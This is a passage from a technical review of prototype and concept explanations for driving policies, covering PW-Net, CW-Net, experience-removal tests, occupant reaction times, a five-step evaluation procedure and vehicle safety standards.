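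Next, a one-layer network compresses the encoded situations to 50 numbers each. One loss gives every action a learnable vector, pulls that action's situations towards it and pushes the others away. (The printed formula has the signs reversed, so anyone implementing it should follow the description in the text.) Another loss preserves the local shape of the data. Around each situation, the program fits a flat, three-dimensional piece to the nearest neighbours. It then computes a similarity $s_{ij}$ between situations, which falls slowly with distance along a piece and quickly with distance away from it. The loss is

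$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}}=\sum_{i,j}\big(2(1-s_{ij})-\lVert h(z_i)-h(z_j)\rVert\big)^2$$

where $h$ is the one-layer network. With the settings from their sensitivity tests, two situations one unit apart along a piece have a similarity of 0.71, so the loss tries to place them 0.59 apart. Two situations separated by one unit in the direction away from the piece have a similarity of 0.06 and a target distance of 1.88. This keeps situations together if they belong to the same gradual change, such as a bend getting tighter.

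Finally, the program replaces each action's vector with the nearest recorded situation, much as ProtoPNet projects its prototypes onto real patches. This gives one exemplar per action. PW-Net then trains as usual, with the exemplars fixed. These are the average rewards in four simulators:

| Source of the exemplars | Car Racing | Bipedal Walker | Lunar Lander | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 219.56 | 312.32 | 214.75 | 12.07 |
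| Automatic selection | 220.91 | 312.10 | 218.01 | 14.96 |
| PW-Net's usual selection | 220.72 | 308.27 | 216.38 | 10.72 |
| Learned jointly with the wrapper | −10.23 | 197.85 | 131.01 | 8.64 |
| Cluster centres | −1.56 | −105.68 | −423.41 | −19.47 |

In Car Racing, automatic selection beat the original policy by 1.35 points, with a reported uncertainty of 0.85 on each figure. The difference is too small to claim an improvement, but it suggests the wrapper didn't make the driving worse. The comparison with hand-picked exemplars is weaker because Vamshi and Yang copied PW-Net's Car Racing and Pong results from the 2023 paper instead of rerunning them.

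### Why jointly learned prototypes failed

The version that scored −10.23 learned its prototypes while learning to drive, using clustering and separation losses like ProtoPNet's. Vamshi and Yang concluded that finding prototypes and learning to act should be separate stages.

The steering example suggests how the two aims could conflict. A gentle right bend has to stay between the two exemplars to produce a steering value of 0.38. A clustering loss would pull it towards the right-hand exemplar, and a separation loss would push it away from the left-hand one, so the car would steer too sharply. Each error would change what the car encounters next, and a few might take it off the track. In the two-stage method, these losses affect only the choice of exemplars, because the second stage trains the wrapper only to imitate the original policy. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment isolates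 the cause.

Borzillo and colleagues show that joint learning can succeed. Their Shared-PW-Net learns a common pool of prototypes and assigns them to actions, as ProtoPool assigns prototypes to bird species. It scored 219.35 in Car Racing, about the same as the original policy. With four prototypes, it scored 219.20 when they started as the centres of clusters of recorded situations, compared with 211.48 when they started at random.

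Borzillo and colleagues also tried two simpler networks with learned prototypes, and both earned a reward of about 112. One network projected its prototypes onto real situations regularly during training, and the other did so only at the end. The second network's actions were much further from the original policy's, but the two rewards were almost identical, so late projection doesn't explain why they were low.

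The cluster centres in the table were also fixed before the wrapper was trained, and they did very badly, so separating the stages isn't enough either. The quality of the starting prototypes and how they are assigned to actions probably matter at least as much as whether they are learned jointly.

### Foreseeing failures on unfamiliar roads

In a user study, Kenny and colleagues found that PW-Net's exemplars helped people judge when to trust a policy and improved their performance on the task, compared with standard explanation methods and no explanation. Vamshi and Yang ran another study to test whether automatically chosen exemplars would also help.

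Two groups of 25 people took part in the study. One group saw the exemplars for the Car Racing policy, and the other read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Both groups saw the same 20 situations and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. Ten situations came from the ordinary track, where the car drove safely. The car failed in the other ten, which had new road types and red obstacles.

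The groups gave similar ratings on the ordinary track. On the unfamiliar roads, people without exemplars tended to overestimate safety, while people with exemplars gave ratings closer to what happened. One explanation is that the exemplars showed people what the policy had been trained on, so they could see that a red obstacle was new.

The statistical support for this is weak. Vamshi and Yang plot the ratings but report no significance test or effect size. Each person rated ten unfamiliar situations, but ratings from the same person aren't independent, so a proper test would average each person's ratings and compare the 25 averages in one group with the 25 in the other. With groups of that size, the test would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

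Another weakness of the design is that the car failed in every unfamiliar situation and succeeded in every familiar one, so a participant could do well by distrusting anything that looked new. Including unfamiliar roads that the car handled safely would have shown whether the exemplars helped people predict failure or only recognise novelty. The control group also saw only text instead of exemplars, so the study can't show whether other pictures of ordinary driving would have helped as much.

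Participants also rated how well each exemplar represented its action. They slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for every action except acceleration, where the two sets did about equally well.

### Replacing exemplars with named scenarios

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), a team from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, replaced the exemplars with named types of scenario for a car on a real road. They call the result CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network.

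The underlying planner receives a list of the objects around the car from the perception system, rather than camera images, and generates several candidate paths. An encoder combines each path with the scene into a vector, and a final layer turns the vector into a score for how human the path looks. The planner chooses the path with the highest score. It learned this scoring from 80 hours of expert driving.

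CW-Net replaces the final layer of a trained planner with two new ones. The first predicts concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the second computes each path's score from those concepts alone. The concept layer learns from scenario labels in the training data, and the scoring layer learns to give the highest scores to the paths the original planner would choose. The rest of the network stays frozen. In simulation, CW-Net's driving scores differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure.

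Kenny and colleagues describe the explanations as causally faithful because every score depends on the concepts. This is true of the calculation, but the explanation on the dashboard is incomplete because it gives the concept probabilities only for the chosen path, and the choice depends on how they differ between paths. Suppose "approaching stopped vehicle" has a probability of 80% for the path that stops and 70% for the path that continues. If the scoring layer rewards that concept, the car stops because of the ten-point difference, which the passenger doesn't see. The difference is also hard to interpret, because the label describes the scene, which is the same for both paths.

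CW-Net often reported concepts that didn't apply. On scenes not used in training, its average precision was 23% and its average recall was 77%. For a concept with these scores, the network would detect it in 77 of every 100 scenes where it applied, but would also report it in about 258 scenes where it didn't. A wrong concept can still be a faithful explanation, because the planner acts on it. But if a concept's name fits only about a quarter of the scenes that activate it, the concept may stand for something broader, such as any reason to slow down.

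### Three incidents on a closed course

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a self-driving car and tested it on a closed course or private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. They describe three incidents in which the explanations proved useful. Because these are selected examples, they don't show how often the explanations help.

In one incident, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from parked vehicles, the probability of that concept fell and the car set off again. This fits the displayed explanation, although moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. The test used a variant of CW-Net's architecture, so it is weaker evidence about the main design.

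In another test, the car repeatedly braked beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked shortly before the car stopped, although no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone and repeated the drive, and the car stopped at the same place with almost the same pattern of speed and concept probability. This is the best of the three tests because it changed only the suspected cause and showed that the driver's explanation was wrong. It doesn't show what made the planner detect a stopped vehicle.

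In the remaining incident, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began engaging the self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have caused a collision. Separate safety rules had stopped the car. The driver was right to be cautious, though a poor concept classifier could also have produced such a low reading.

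The cyclist incident is the strongest argument for this kind of display, because the car's behaviour did not reveal the fault. An engineer who watched only the stops would have concluded that the planner could handle cyclists.

### Changing what people believe about the car

Kenny and colleagues then recreated the incidents online for 120 people. One group saw CW-Net's explanation of each incident, and the other saw a generic explanation. Participants rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken belief. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a highly significant difference. The reported effect size of 1.58 standard deviations is consistent with the published averages and spreads.

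The statistics are much better than those of the Car Racing study, but the question is narrower. The researchers already knew that the driver's belief was wrong, and the explanation named a different cause. A false but convincing explanation might have lowered agreement just as much. The study also had no incidents where the driver's first guess was right, so it can't show whether CW-Net's explanations would lead people to abandon correct beliefs.

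*Nature* published a later version of the work in September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that this version includes larger online studies, based on real driving situations in Las Vegas, in which the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict the car's behaviour. That is a more useful result than disagreement with a mistaken belief. The article also reports that training on 130 million labelled scenes lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately, which is hard to reconcile with a precision of 23% unless the concept classifier improved after the preprint.

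Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that dropping exemplars limits CW-Net's explanations. CW-Net can report that the car is stopping because the scene resembles those labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but it can't show why it treated them as similar. In the incident with the cone, an exemplar might have shown the engineers which recorded scene the planner was matching to the current one, and perhaps what the two had in common. The team suggests combining named scenarios with exemplars in future work.

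### Resembling a past situation and depending on it

An exemplar shows that the current situation resembles an earlier one, and in PW-Net this similarity determines the action. But even a very good exemplar doesn't show that the policy learned the action from that earlier situation. Vamshi and Yang took their exemplars from drives recorded after the policy had finished training, so those recordings can't have influenced what it learned.

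One can test whether a decision depends on a past experience by removing that experience from training and seeing whether the decision changes. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) did this in *D'BEAST* for a simple driving policy in the CARLA simulator. The policy drives a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Every 0.2 seconds, it chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals.

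This driver has no neural network. It describes each situation by seven coarse features, such as speed and position in the lane, and stores a value $Q$ for every action in every situation. After each training step, it moves the value of the action it took towards the reward $r$ plus the value of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\gamma = 0.98$ discounts later rewards slightly. If the episode ends, the term for the next situation is zero.

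Irfan and colleagues logged every update, so they can replay the training exactly, with or without chosen experiences. They call a step a bad experience if it involves an event such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. In some replays they skip the bad experiences, and in others they keep them but remove the penalties, to separate the effect of the event from the effect of the penalty.

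In an invented example, going straight has a value of 40 and braking while steering left has a value of 38. The car goes straight and leaves the road, with a penalty of 100. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no other reward, the value of going straight becomes 40 + 0.1 × (−100 − 40) = 26, so the driver will brake next time. If a replay skips this experience, the value stays at 40 and the driver goes straight. If the replay removes only the penalty, the value becomes 40 + 0.1 × (0 − 40) = 36, and the driver still brakes because the end of the episode is enough to lower the value below 38.

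Training had six stages, each building on the one before. The table gives the number of successful drives from 40 test positions. Each replay changed only the experiences from its own stage or, for the full task, only those from the last 1,200 episodes.

| Stage | All experiences | Bad experiences skipped | Penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
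| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The bad experiences clearly mattered on the full task. However, they made up 22% of its updates, and Irfan and colleagues didn't test removing an equal number of ordinary ones, so some of the collapse may be due to the reduced training. In the straight-road, turn and parked-vehicle stages, neither kind of replay changed the result by more than two drives.

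The results for individual decisions are more informative. Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions made shortly before one of the altered drivers failed. For each, they looked for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the fully trained driver's choice if the experiences, or only their penalties, were removed. In 46 cases, a small group was enough to make it choose the same action as the failing driver, and in 25 of those the group was a single experience. Removing the same number of bad experiences, picked at random from elsewhere in the log, never changed the driver's choice.

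In one case, the trained policy braked and steered left at a junction instead of accelerating straight ahead. It scored braking 6.14 points higher. In training episode 435, it had accelerated straight ahead in the same situation and left the road. Without that experience, the policy scored going straight 1.49 points higher. With the experience but without its penalty, it scored braking 0.48 points higher. The penalty therefore shifted the scores toward braking by 5.66 points, and the rest of the experience shifted them by 1.97.

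An exemplar for this decision would probably show another junction where braking was right, but the decision depended on an experience in which the driver did the opposite and crashed. In 15 of the 46 cases, the responsible experiences came from the situation that the rejected action led to, so a search for situations similar to the original one could easily miss them.

Irfan and colleagues also checked whether these choices affected the outcome. In nine drives, they let a failing driver take the car as far as the decision in question, then handed control to the fully trained driver. The trained driver reached the goal in three drives. In the other six, the handover came too late to keep the car on the road. When they removed the responsible experiences from its training, it failed in all nine.

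These results apply to a single training run. Many of the driver's choices on the full task were near ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, so they were easy to overturn. Bad experiences weren't always the only cause, since removing ordinary experiences also changed the choice in 6 of the 26 decisions where the test was possible. Replay also differs from retraining, because a driver retrained without those experiences would have explored different situations.

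The method is exact only because the driver stores its values in a table, where each update changes only one entry. In a neural network, each update changes weights that many situations share, so researchers would have to retrain the network or estimate the effect of each experience and check the estimate.

Kenny and colleagues claim that CW-Net's scenario types show which parts of the training data influence the car's behaviour at each moment. But the concept scores show only which labelled scenes the planner represents similarly to the current one. To test for influence, the team could retrain the original planner without the scenes of stopped vehicles and drive past the spot where the cone had stood. If the car still braked there, those scenes would not have been necessary for the fault.

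## Deciding whether a prototype explanation is good enough for a vehicle

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) propose adding a prototype layer to a car's vision system so that the system can explain, while the car is moving, what it has recognised. In their example, a person in a self-driving car has a screen and an emergency stop button. The screen shows nobody ahead and the car keeps going, but the person sees someone crossing the road and presses the button in time to prevent an accident.

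This is a thought experiment, and the accuracy results cited in support come from classifying digits, clothing, birds and cars, one object at a time.

### What the screen shows when nothing matches

A prototype explanation shows matches, but the important fact in this example is a missing match. What the occupant sees depends on the design. ProtoPNet always has best matches to display, even if their scores are low. ProtoSeg has to label the pedestrian's pixels as something, so it might colour them as a pole and show a training picture of a pole. PIP-Net can score every class near zero, which would leave the screen blank.

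When the screen shows no pedestrian, the occupant can't tell whether the system missed one, because the screen has room for only a few matches. If it shows the best three and the pedestrian ranks fourth, the pedestrian won't appear even though the car is about to brake. Suppose the system detects 990 of 1,000 pedestrians and the screen leaves out 5% of those detected. About 60 pedestrians would be missing from the screen, but the system would have detected about 50 of them. If the occupant pressed the stop button for each missing pedestrian, about five out of six presses would be unnecessary, and sudden stops can cause rear-end collisions.

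A screen that draws a box around every detected object would show just as well that the system had missed the pedestrian, without any prototypes. Prototypes give more information when the system has mistaken the pedestrian for something else, because the picture of the pole shows what it matched the pedestrian to. That would help an engineer fix the fault, but the occupant only needs to know that the car hasn't recognised a person.

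### How long the occupant has

Let $D$ be the distance to the pedestrian when the screen first reveals the error, $v$ the car's speed and $a$ its deceleration under hard braking. The time left before the car has to start braking is

$$t = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

A plausible value of $D$ is 80 metres, the distance within which a vision component must detect stop signs in 95% of frames in a worked example from *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). The table uses the same distance for a pedestrian and 25 metres for one who steps out from between parked cars, and assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s².

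| Speed | Error visible at 80 m | Error visible at 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.9 s | 2.3 s |
| 50 km/h | 4.6 s | 0.6 s |
| 80 km/h | 1.7 s | Too late |
| 100 km/h | 0.6 s | Too late |

In this time, the occupant has to compare the road with the screen, decide that the error is real and press the button. One blank frame isn't enough evidence, since even a component that meets Hawkins's requirement can miss the sign in one frame out of twenty. If the road is slippery enough to halve the deceleration, the occupant loses all of the 1.7 seconds available at 80 km/h.

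The screen has one advantage over watching what the car does. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes gently for a pedestrian, at 2 m/s², has to start about 48 metres away. Without a screen, an occupant can't tell that something is wrong until the car passes that point, and then has 2.3 seconds left. A screen that reveals the error at 80 metres doubles that to 4.6 seconds. But this helps only an occupant who constantly watches both the road and the screen, which few people would buy a self-driving car to do.

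### Who needs the explanation, and when

Atakishiyev and colleagues divide the audience for explanations into road users, developers, regulators and insurers, and company executives. Grouping people by how soon they need an explanation is more useful for judging whether it is good enough.

| User | Question | Time available | Useful form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What caused this error, and did the repair work? | Hours to weeks | All scores, weights and exemplars, with the means to rerun the model |
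| Safety driver | In which situations should I expect a failure? | Seconds on the road, longer between drives | One or two exemplars, and a warning when all scores are low |
| Passenger | Has the car detected that hazard? | A few seconds at most | A plain picture of the detected objects |
| Accident investigator | What did the system compute at the time? | Weeks or months | Recorded scores and the exact version of the model |

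Prototypes suit developers best, because comparing pictures takes time and developers have it. A safety driver can also study them between drives and then change how she uses the car, much as the driver in the CW-Net tests began engaging the system at lower speeds. A passenger probably gains little from them.

Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a case an investigator might face, the "Molly problem" posed by the International Telecommunication Union. An empty self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and there are no witnesses. They recommend post-hoc explanations for such cases, but recorded prototype scores would be better evidence because the model itself used those scores. In another of their examples, researchers at the security company McAfee put a sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85 mph. A prototype record could show which training picture the altered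 sign matched.

The record has to be small enough to store. A pruned ProtoSeg has 128 prototypes and 32,768 positions, so at two bytes per score, its similarity scores take about 8 megabytes per frame, or 84 megabytes per second at ten frames per second. Storing only each prototype's highest score and the position of that score would take about half a kilobyte per frame. An investigator could also recompute the scores from stored images, but only if the vehicle saved them losslessly, since Hoffmann and colleagues found that JPEG compression changes similarity scores.

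### Step 1: compare the model with the same model without prototypes

A builder can test a prototype explanation in five steps. The order matters because it avoids spending time explaining a model that drives badly, or asking people to judge an explanation that doesn't reflect the model's decision. The numerical limits suggested here are examples, and the builder should set the real ones before testing begins.

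Both versions need the same backbone, pretraining and data, since ProtoSeg's disadvantage looked much smaller when the pretraining differed. The builder also has to train the baseline rather than copy a published score. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) gives three scores for a driving model called TCP on a public test in the CARLA simulator: 69 as published, 48 in another team's reproduction and 58.6 in the paper's own. A prototype model could look ten points better or worse depending on which of these it was compared with.

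The main measure should be the number of missed pedestrians and other dangerous errors, broken down by distance and lighting. Complete drives in a simulator should follow. The prototype version fails if the test can't rule out an unacceptable increase in these errors, and ruling one out requires a large test. Suppose both versions really miss 2% of pedestrians. A test with 2,000 pedestrians for each version could rule out only an increase of more than about 0.7 percentage points, which is a third more misses. With 20,000, it could rule out an increase of more than about 0.2 points. Running both versions on the same images would reduce the number of pedestrians needed.

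### Step 2: remove the highlighted evidence

Blacking out pixels, the usual way to test faithfulness, produces images that no road camera would record. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) instead used an image-editing model to turn green lights red and add stop signs or pedestrians, while keeping the car's past motion and intended route the same. In one example, turning the light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop.

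To test a prototype explanation, the builder should find scenes with a single reason to stop, remove the object that the explanation highlights, and see whether the car still stops. As a control, she should make an equally large edit elsewhere in the image. If removing a highlighted red light cancels 85 of 100 stops and the control edits cancel four, the light clearly mattered. If the numbers are 30 and 25, the explanation fails. It also fails if the car still makes most of the stops after the removal, even if the control edits change nothing.

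The camera may not be the main influence on the plan. Gagvani and colleagues measured what caused the variation in their planner's internal features. The intended route accounted for 26.1%, past motion for 24.0%, and the image for 14.3% alone and another 18.5% in combination with the other two. A car that is already braking might therefore keep braking whatever is in front of it. The builder should also swap in different past motion while keeping the image the same. If the planner no longer stops the car but the display still gives a red light as the reason for its decision, the explanation has left out a cause.

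### Step 3: change the view slightly

At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, a car moves 1.4 metres between frames. The scene hardly changes, so the explanation should usually stay the same. The builder should test whether it does on consecutive frames, and on single frames with small shifts, compression, rain and changes in brightness.

The explanation fails if it often switches to a different object while the original is still in view and the action is unchanged. At ten frames per second, a switch in 5% of frames would mean one every two seconds, while a limit of 1% would allow one every ten seconds. The explanation also fails if it stays the same after the highlighted object has disappeared. This second test is needed because a display that always showed the same exemplar would pass the first.

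Averaging the scores over ten frames would reduce the flicker, but the average would cover a second of driving, or 14 metres at 50 km/h. The builder has to include this delay in the last step.

### Step 4: ask people to predict failures

This test should use unfamiliar scenes, and the car should handle about half of them safely, unlike in Vamshi and Yang's Car Racing study. A participant who distrusts anything new would then be right only about half the time.

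One group should see the prototypes, a second should see a plain display of detected objects, and a third should see pictures of ordinary driving unrelated to the decision. The prototypes are not good enough if the people who see them predict the car's failures no better than those who see the plain display. They are also not good enough if people catch more failures only by rejecting more safe drives, or if a convincing exemplar makes people trust the car in a scene where it fails. The study needs about 64 people per group to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

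Test participants should resemble the intended users. Results from online volunteers with unlimited time are weak evidence of how a safety driver would perform with two seconds, so tests of a display meant for use on the road need a time limit.

### Step 5: measure the delay in the vehicle

The builder should measure the time from the camera's exposure to the braking command and, separately, the time from exposure to the explanation appearing. Both should be measured on the vehicle's own computer with all its other software running. A single late frame can matter, so the average delay isn't enough. An extra tenth of a second before braking adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h and 2.2 metres at 80 km/h.

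The model has to meet the deadline for the action even on its slowest frames, and the explanation has to appear early enough for its user to act on it. The vehicle needs the similarity scores before it can decide, but it can draw the heat maps and fetch the exemplars after sending the command. If the explanation is for a developer or investigator, that work can wait until after the drive. A rough timing test at the start of the project would avoid months of work on a design as slow as ScaleProtoSeg, whose published version processed about five frames per second.

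### Other ways to explain an end-to-end driving model

End-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path or driving commands, have attracted several other explanation methods. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn make the network's feature maps respond to different places in the image. They first rescale each map so that its values act as shares of the map's attention, with less total weight for weakly active maps. If $\hat s^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the value of map $l$ at position $(i,j)$, the additional loss is

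$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j}\max_l \hat s^{\,l}_{ij}$$

The loss is −1 when two equally active maps each put all their weight on the same position, but it falls to −2 when they put it on different positions. Training therefore favours maps that focus on different positions.

In one of the simulator's towns, the highlighted area covered 60% of the pedestrian boxes on average, compared with 7% for TCP. But a map that highlighted the whole image would cover every pedestrian, and in both models only about 1% of the highlighted area was on pedestrians, so a viewer could hardly tell from the map that a pedestrian was important. The car drove better on the public test, where its score rose from 58.6 to 70.7. On a separate set of routes, it ran fewer red lights but committed more stop-sign violations. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn connect the better driving with better interpretability, but the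 new loss may have caused both.

A sparse autoencoder approximates a trained model's internal vector $x$ as $x \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are a learned dictionary and most entries of $z$ are zero. Each dictionary entry should stand for one recognisable thing. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied this to two driving models and found entries for cars ahead, intersections and lane markings. One entry for a car ahead also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars queue at lights. In one of the models, removing the rear camera changed none of the entries, so the model apparently didn't use it, which a list of matching exemplars wouldn't reveal.

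The entries can also be switched off. Setting three suspicious ones to zero raised the overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original model without the autoencoder. The car collided less often and stayed on the road more, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so some of the gain came from driving more cautiously.

Motzkus and Bernhard also tried dictionaries whose entries had to be mixtures of real data points, which makes them the closest version to prototypes. These achieved a driving score of only 0.151, while an ordinary dictionary of the same size reached 0.552. They suspect that the entries memorised particular scenarios, because the dataset contains many frames from the same drives. A builder who takes prototypes from recorded drives faces the same risk and should test them on drives that supplied none of the prototypes.

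Their study also shows why the missing pedestrian is a difficult case. The part of one model that scores obedience to traffic lights gives its highest score when there is no traffic light. The car then drives on because there is no problem. Heat maps explain this poorly, as Motzkus and Bernhard point out, and a prototype has no matching patch to show.

Gagvani and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that responded when they edited a red light, stop sign or pedestrian into an image. They then turned those features up by hand to check whether this made the planner brake. The directions of the two effects agreed in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation was only 0.172. Many features that respond to a hazard apparently have little to do with braking for it. The planner never drove, even in a simulator, so the effect of these changes over a whole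 drive is unknown.

| Method | What it adds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | A real example to compare with the scene, and its exact contribution to the score | Causes without a matching patch, such as a clear road |
| Spread-out feature maps (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn) | The places the network responds to, in a model tested on full simulated drives | What the network recognised there |
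| Sparse dictionary (Motzkus and Bernhard) | Features nobody thought to look for, which an engineer can switch off | Reliable names for the features |
| Image edits (Gagvani and colleagues) | Whether a change on the road changes the plan | The calculation that links the two |

Image edits are the most useful addition to prototypes, because they can show that an exemplar is irrelevant to the plan.

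### What the safety rules ask for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives guidance on AI in safety-related vehicle functions. Its introduction says that detailed requirements for every AI product aren't possible because the uses vary so much and the technology changes so fast. For each project, manufacturers should instead build an assurance argument, which is a structured, evidence-backed case that the remaining risk is acceptable. No heading in the document's table of contents concerns explaining single decisions.

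Explanations can still serve as evidence in such an argument. ISO's draft of August 2024 lists "attention or saliency maps" and "interpretable latent features" among the possible development measures, but in an informative annex, which sets no requirements. In his worked example, Hawkins derives three safety requirements for recognising stop signs, which limit missed signs, false detections and errors in position. A component could meet all three without providing any explanation.

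The UN rules also focus on the whole system. The UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared validation method. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a Japanese co-chair explained during the drafting that the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

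Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that, under the draft, vehicles must be able to record safety-relevant information about how the automated system performed. This is the requirement closest to an explanation. An investigator could use such a record, but speed, position and detected objects might satisfy the rule without any similarity scores. A detailed clause could still require explanations of single decisions, so a manufacturer should check the text of the adopted regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation No. 185.

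Atakishiyev and colleagues would give explanations a much larger role. They suggest that regulators question a driving system about its intended behaviour and approve it if enough of the explanations are correct and safe. Relying mainly on this test would be risky because a system can give a correct explanation and still act wrongly, as the model in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* did.

Bosch, Motional and the automotive supplier AUMOVIO, where Motzkus works, have taken part in some of this research, but none of these studies reports using a prototype network in a production vehicle.
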